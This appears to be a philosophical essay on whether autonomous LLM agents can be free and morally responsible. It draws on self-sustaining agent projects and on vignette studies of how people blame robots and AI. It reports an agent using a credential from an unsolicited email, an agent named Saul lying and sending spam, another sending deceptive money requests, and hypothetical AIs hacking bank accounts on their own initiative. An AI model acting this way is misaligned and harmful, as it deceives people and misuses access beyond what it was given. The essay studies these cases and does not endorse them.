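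Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a later, more dramatic version of the story, in which the researchers walked away, five agents ran out of money and shut down, and sami survived by supporting itself. Enterprise DNA warns that its source is a single thread on X. The published record contradicts the thread up to mid-June, because the researchers were still helping the agents and paying for them during that time. Sami may have kept running after that, but there is no good evidence that it paid for itself. According to *The Second Hundred*, by day 99 it had written 98 essays and found one buyer for the collection.

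The agents did become more active without being prompted. Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 chat messages, and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first almost all the messages were reactive, but later most were spontaneous. However, the steep rise came after the researchers changed the agents' standing instructions. The original instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own, and the new ones described it as artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that this plausibly caused much of the rise. If so, the agents were still, to some extent, following instructions when they started conversations.

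In *$600 to Live* (2026), sami gives its original instructions as "Live freely." In another post from its first days, sami (2026) says a human collaborator told it that building only to order would make it just a tool. Both messages encouraged sami to be more than a tool, but neither was an instruction to write essays.

There is better evidence of individual tastes. An agent called uro used the same language model as sami, but it composed more than a thousand pieces of music while sami mostly wrote essays. The model can't explain that difference. The agents' self-directed output also became easier to tell apart over the first several weeks, which suggests that their accumulated memories shaped what they did. The researchers kept changing the system during the run, so they can't say how much each factor contributed.

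Strangers could also steer the agents. Sami built a small game largely because someone on a forum asked for one. Another agent, liv, accepted a credential from an unsolicited email and used it before checking who had sent it. Afterwards the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. Working without the researchers' instructions had left them open to instructions from anyone else, and they could not be said to direct themselves until they had some judgment about whom to believe.

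### Which dependencies remain

| System | Who wrote the first program | Who supplies power or money | Who set the goal | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-III | Engineers | Researchers stocked the food | Engineers | Researchers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers, using a company's language model | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Absolute Zero | Researchers, using a company's language model | Researchers | Researchers wrote the formula; the model picks puzzles | Researchers |
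| OpenLife agents | Researchers, using several companies' models | Researchers, apart from tiny earnings | Researchers asked for persistence; agents pick activities | Researchers |
| Conway automaton | Wen and contributors, using companies' models | Its creator at first, then its customers if it finds any | Whoever starts it | Whoever runs or hosts it |
| iLands agents | The company and its users | Largely the company | The company made earning necessary; agents look for work | The company |
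| Saul | Bottleneck Labs, using OpenAI's model | Bottleneck Labs | Bottleneck Labs | Bottleneck Labs |

Every cell in the table shows some form of dependence on people, but some of these dependencies matter more than others. Those in the first column don't rule out moral agency by themselves, since people don't write their own first program either. Nor do those in the last column, since a prisoner whom the guards can lock up at any moment is still a moral agent. The column for goals is the most important, and there the machines have made partial progress. Several pick their own activities, but no one has shown that any machine in the table examined the aim behind its activities and rejected it for a reason.

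These systems show that a machine can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. Opportunity generated its own power but followed orders, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code but ran on electricity that others supplied. OpenLife shows that one agent can meet all three conditions in part. Nothing in its results suggests that an agent couldn't meet them more fully. Sami would have broken even by selling three books a day, and agents' skills are improving quickly.

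If the agent's money had come from readers instead of researchers, the agent would be no better at understanding why it is wrong to deceive a reader. Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal status that would let a court reach a self-funding agent's money, but they call the motivation "pragmatic rather than moral".

An agent can do something that looks wrong without meeting the conditions for being self-directing and self-sustaining. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agent Saul lied and sent spam while running on the company's money and pursuing the company's goal. Saul had been told to grow the business "as much as possible, now", so the company bears considerable responsibility. Whether Saul is also responsible depends on whether it could recognise that lying was a reason to stop.

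The agents' conduct towards other people is more relevant to moral agency than their accounts. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes an email from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent said its rules forbade forging documents or using its operator's identity. If it kept those rules and missed its target, it might have done so out of respect for the people it could have cheated, or only because it was following instructions. The same doubt would apply to an automaton that followed Conway's protected rules, which require it to accept its own end rather than harm anyone.

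In an email to Futurism, Yun wrote that it had not pitched to one publication because of its policy against AI-written submissions. If that is true, Yun put the publication's wishes ahead of a chance to earn money it needed. It also sent unsolicited emails asking for money, with a profile picture that looked like a child. To learn whether the policy mattered to Yun, researchers would need to know what its instructions were, who chose the picture, and what it would have done if nobody could have found out.

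## What experiments show about when people see machines as free and responsible

Anyone can form an opinion about whether Saul was to blame for the spam without knowing how Saul works. Philosophers began running experiments on such opinions around 2000. At first, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they mainly wanted to know whether ordinary people think determinism rules out free will. Most of the experiments use vignettes, or short invented stories. Researchers write several versions that differ in some detail, usually give each participant one version at random, and compare the average answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail probably caused the difference.

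### Robots with and without experiences

Himma thinks a moral agent must be conscious, and many non-philosophers seem to hold a similar view. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) asked 179 adults to imagine humanoid machines that look, talk and act just like people. In one version the machines feel pain, have emotions and consciously deliberate. In the other they do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!" One of these machines, Sal, notices that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it.

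Participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 6, with higher numbers for stronger agreement. Agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 when he was conscious and 2.97 when he wasn't. Ratings of moral responsibility, blame and control followed much the same pattern. Whether Sal was honest or a thief made no difference to the free will ratings.

Another of Shepherd's experiments suggests that people care more about conscious control than about whether an action fits someone's values. Its 144 participants read about Jim, who has no conscious control over his left hand. When Jim punched a man with his right hand, people thought he did it freely, whether he was a proud brawler (5.80) or a pacifist (5.37). When the punch came from his left hand, the ratings fell to 2.91 and 2.14. Yet people leaned towards holding the brawler morally responsible for the left-handed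 punch (4.03), though not the pacifist (3.37). So people may blame someone for an action they don't consider free.

The two versions of Sal differ in more than one way, because the nonconscious machine lacks conscious deliberation as well as feelings. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to find out which aspects of consciousness matter. In their second study, 278 students read about robots that either had conscious experiences or only appeared to, then rated the robots' free will, responsibility, emotions, sensations and reasoning. They rated the conscious robots slightly higher on free will, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), and no higher on moral responsibility.

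Students who thought the robots could feel emotions tended to attribute more free will to them. Once the researchers took those emotion ratings into account, describing the robots as conscious made no further difference to how much free will students attributed to them. Believing that the robots could experience music or the smell of food didn't help predict these judgments. The best predictor was believing that they could feel a group of emotions that included guilt, pride and regret. Nahmias and colleagues call these emotions "Strawsonian", after the philosopher Peter Strawson, who tied responsibility to feelings such as resentment and gratitude. The researchers suggest that people see an agent as free only if its choices matter to it.

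This is plausible, but the study didn't vary emotions separately from sensations. It found a pattern among answers that the same students gave in one sitting, and a student inclined to treat robots as people might have rated everything highly. A story about Mogensen's Artemis, who is conscious but feels no joy or sorrow, would be a better test.

### Learning and freedom from control

Nahmias and colleagues also varied something close to self-programming. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, for example by picking up languages in conversation, while others read that the robots came with every language and all the other information they would need. This had no clear effect on any of the ratings, either in the second study or in an earlier one with 324 students. The researchers suggest that people may think of robots as fully pre-programmed even after reading a few sentences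 to the contrary. Learning a language is also a much smaller change than rewriting one's own code, so a story about a machine like the moth program might have had more effect.

Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, tested freedom from human control more directly. In part of their third study, 148 people read about a humanoid machine that its makers either could or couldn't predict and steer. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the uncontrollable machine higher for free will (3.90 against 2.91) and for making choices. Its rating for moral responsibility wasn't clearly higher (3.51 against 3.27), and its rating for consciousness was, if anything, slightly lower. Even 3.90 is just below the midpoint of 4, so on average participants weren't convinced that the machine had free will.

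People saw the machine as freer when it escaped its makers' control, but not as more responsible. Ordinary opinion therefore gives limited support to the argument that a machine nobody directs is free and so responsible.

Describing a machine as deterministic had a broader effect. Another 152 people read about a humanoid that would always do the same thing given the same inputs, or about one that could act differently. They rated the deterministic machine lower for free will (1.96 against 3.38), moral responsibility (2.23 against 3.50) and even consciousness (3.08 against 3.71). These people may have been incompatibilists, or they may have imagined determinism as something outside the machine that forces it to act, a possibility Björnsson and Shepherd raise. A compatibilist would say that anyone who imagined it this way had misunderstood determinism.

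### An AI that sets its own goal

The most direct test of the condition about goals comes from Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In all three versions of their story, an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown:

1. Henry tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank.
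2. Henry tells it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank.
3. Henry mentions that he hopes to fund a political campaign. The AI works out that money would bring influence, which it has come to value, and hacks the bank on its own account.

Just over fifty people from Britain and the United States read each version. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and Henry each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

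| | Henry sets goal and method | AI chooses method | AI chooses goal and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as cause | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Henry as cause | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| Blame for AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Blame for Henry | 87 | 50 | 49 |

The AI's ratings rose sharply when it chose the method, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. A real difference of about ten points could have gone undetected in groups of this size, though not one as large as the jump between the first two columns. The second version also stressed that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so people may already have thought it was acting for itself.

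A simple explanation for this result is that people blame whoever decided to break the law. If a client asks an accountant to reduce a tax bill and the accountant forges receipts, the forgery is the accountant's fault, and it would be no worse if saving tax had been the accountant's own idea. Blame may therefore depend more on whether an agent could have rejected a harmful method than on whether it chose its final goal.

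Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. When the hacker chose the crime, Henry's blame in that role averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the same role. When the hacker was following an order, the averages were 87 for Henry and 47 for the AI. People seem to excuse a machine for obeying, perhaps because they assume that a man could have refused. However, a separate sample, about seven years older on average, read the reversed stories, so the roles may not explain all of the difference.

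### Whether people get less of the blame

Henry's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the method, but in that version he also no longer asked anyone to rob a bank. The drop may therefore not show that people blame users less when machines act independently.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this problem by keeping the people's conduct the same. In their first study, 145 people read about accidents, such as a factory machine impaling a worker with a metal rod. The machine was described as an "autonomous robot" in some stories and just a "machine" in others. The "autonomous robot" label alone raised the machine's blame by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, mostly because people credited the robot with more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control. The manager responsible for safety got the same blame either way.

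A second study, with 143 people, found a similar difference of 0.35 points. Participants thought neither the robots nor the machines could feel much, so they evidently didn't need to believe a robot had feelings to blame it a little more. But the blame score in both studies included agreement that the robot "caused this accident to happen", and someone can agree with that without thinking the robot did wrong.

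The third study left out the question about causing the accident. Its 282 participants read that a military robot fired during a raid and killed a girl. They blamed the robot more when it was described as sophisticated, with better sensors and planning and less human oversight, than when it was described as simpler (3.53 against 2.95). Both scores are below the midpoint of 4, so on average people leaned against blaming either robot. They blamed the commanding officer almost the same amount in the two versions (5.02 and 5.03), and their blame of the operator didn't differ reliably (4.73 and 4.90).

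Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible for what such a weapon did. These participants readily held the officer and operator responsible, but this doesn't resolve his worry, which was about who deserves blame rather than whom people would blame.

Other studies suggest that blame can shift between agents. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind, and Carro and Lagnado add that this perception reduces the human's accountability. People may also find it convenient to blame an AI because blame does not harm it.

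Carro and Lagnado's later studies added more parties to the story. In one study, a developer had failed to run proper safety tests. In the version where the AI chose the method, Henry's blame averaged 36, compared with 50 in the original story, although the new story also said he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI changed little. In another study, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame was only 28, although he had done nothing different.

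It seems that making a machine more independent doesn't reliably reduce the blame people get, but adding other agents to the story can. A company that wanted to protect one of its managers from blame could therefore describe its system as several agents instead of one.

### Which features affect which judgments

| What changed | Study | Free will | Responsibility or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is conscious | Shepherd | Much higher | Much higher |
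| Robot is conscious | Nahmias and colleagues | Slightly higher | No clear change |
| Robot learns | Nahmias and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Makers can't control it | Björnsson and Shepherd | Higher | No clear change |
| AI chooses the method | Carro and Lagnado | Not measured | Much higher |
| AI also chooses the goal | Carro and Lagnado | Not measured | No clear change |
| Label "autonomous robot" | Dawtry and Callan | Not measured | Slightly higher |

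In Carro and Lagnado's studies, judgments of cause and blame mostly rose and fell together. Judgments of free will seem more separate from both, for people as well as machines. Figdor and Phelan (2015) found in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?* that ordinary people don't think someone needs free will to be morally responsible. However, none of the machine studies in the table measured free will, cause and blame for the same machine, so differences between the studies' stories might explain part of the pattern.

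People also find it hard to separate autonomy from consciousness. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) told 2,702 people about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more to make the AI seem to have a mind and to raise moral concern for AI, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. Describing the AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. So some of Shepherd's participants may have assumed that the conscious Sal had a life and plans of his own, though the story mentioned neither.

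People are also willing to treat machines as moral agents without treating them as moral patients. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that participants in one study gave an "advanced robot" a blame rating near the middle of the scale, while those in another placed AI further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees or murderers. Many people seem to find this combination natural, although Floridi and Sanders dismissed it.

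None of these experiments varied whether a machine secured its own energy or tried to protect itself. Researchers could fill this gap with eight versions of the moth story, one for each combination of self-programming, own energy and own goals. If the energy condition matters as little as the example of the patient on life support suggests, people shouldn't blame the program more when it pays for its own electricity.

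### Whether ordinary judgments are evidence

A few sentences about an imaginary robot may not convey the intended idea. In one of Shepherd's experiments, 99 people read that a man punched someone he couldn't consciously see, and 40 of them still said he was aware of throwing the punch. More than a quarter of those who read about the nonconscious Sal didn't accept that such a machine made sense. The question can also be ambiguous, because "responsible" can mean "to blame" or just "the cause".

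The participants were mostly students at one American university or paid online survey respondents, so they may not represent their own countries, let alone the world. The earlier humanoid studies also took place before anyone had worked with an LLM agent. And telling a researcher that a robot deserves 74 points of blame has no consequences, unlike a juror's verdict.

Better samples and clearer stories would show more accurately which features the ordinary concept of responsibility depends on, but whether that would be evidence about responsibility itself is disputed. Shepherd gives two reasons for taking lay opinion seriously. First, philosophers often support their theories by appealing to intuitions that they say everyone shares, and a survey can check whether everyone does. Second, free will and responsibility are part of how people understand themselves, so a theory that ignored the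 ordinary concepts would be about something else.

The opposite view is that surveys only show what people think. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, and a survey of the townspeople might have found that most blamed the pig, but that wouldn't have made it a moral agent. Defenders of lay judgment can answer that we reject those verdicts because of another common belief, that blame requires understanding what one has done. Ordinary judgments can correct one another, so they may be evidence even though some are wrong.

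This reply seems right, but it means some judgments should count much more than others. A judgment deserves little weight if it changes with details that can't matter, such as whether a story describes an AI as one system or two. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites research that found another example, in which people gave an autonomously behaving robot more blame or credit even when its autonomy hadn't directly contributed to the result.

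These findings are also easy to over-interpret. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* uses studies by Shepherd and by Nahmias and colleagues to argue against List, whose conditions for free will don't include consciousness. It concludes that a system that can't feel guilt or pride can't be meaningfully responsible. But in the second study by Nahmias and colleagues, describing the robots as conscious didn't make them seem more responsible. List could also reply that his theory is about what free will is, and that most people may be wrong about it.

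Nahmias and colleagues think that anyone who gives this reply should explain why people make the mistake. One possible reason they mention is that people have assumed that every agent they have met and considered responsible was also conscious. Someone who had only seen birds fly might conclude that flying requires feathers. If people came to blame LLM agents without thinking of them as conscious, the link between consciousness and free will might weaken. Philosophers would then have to decide whether people had corrected a mistake or started using the words differently, and another survey couldn't settle that.
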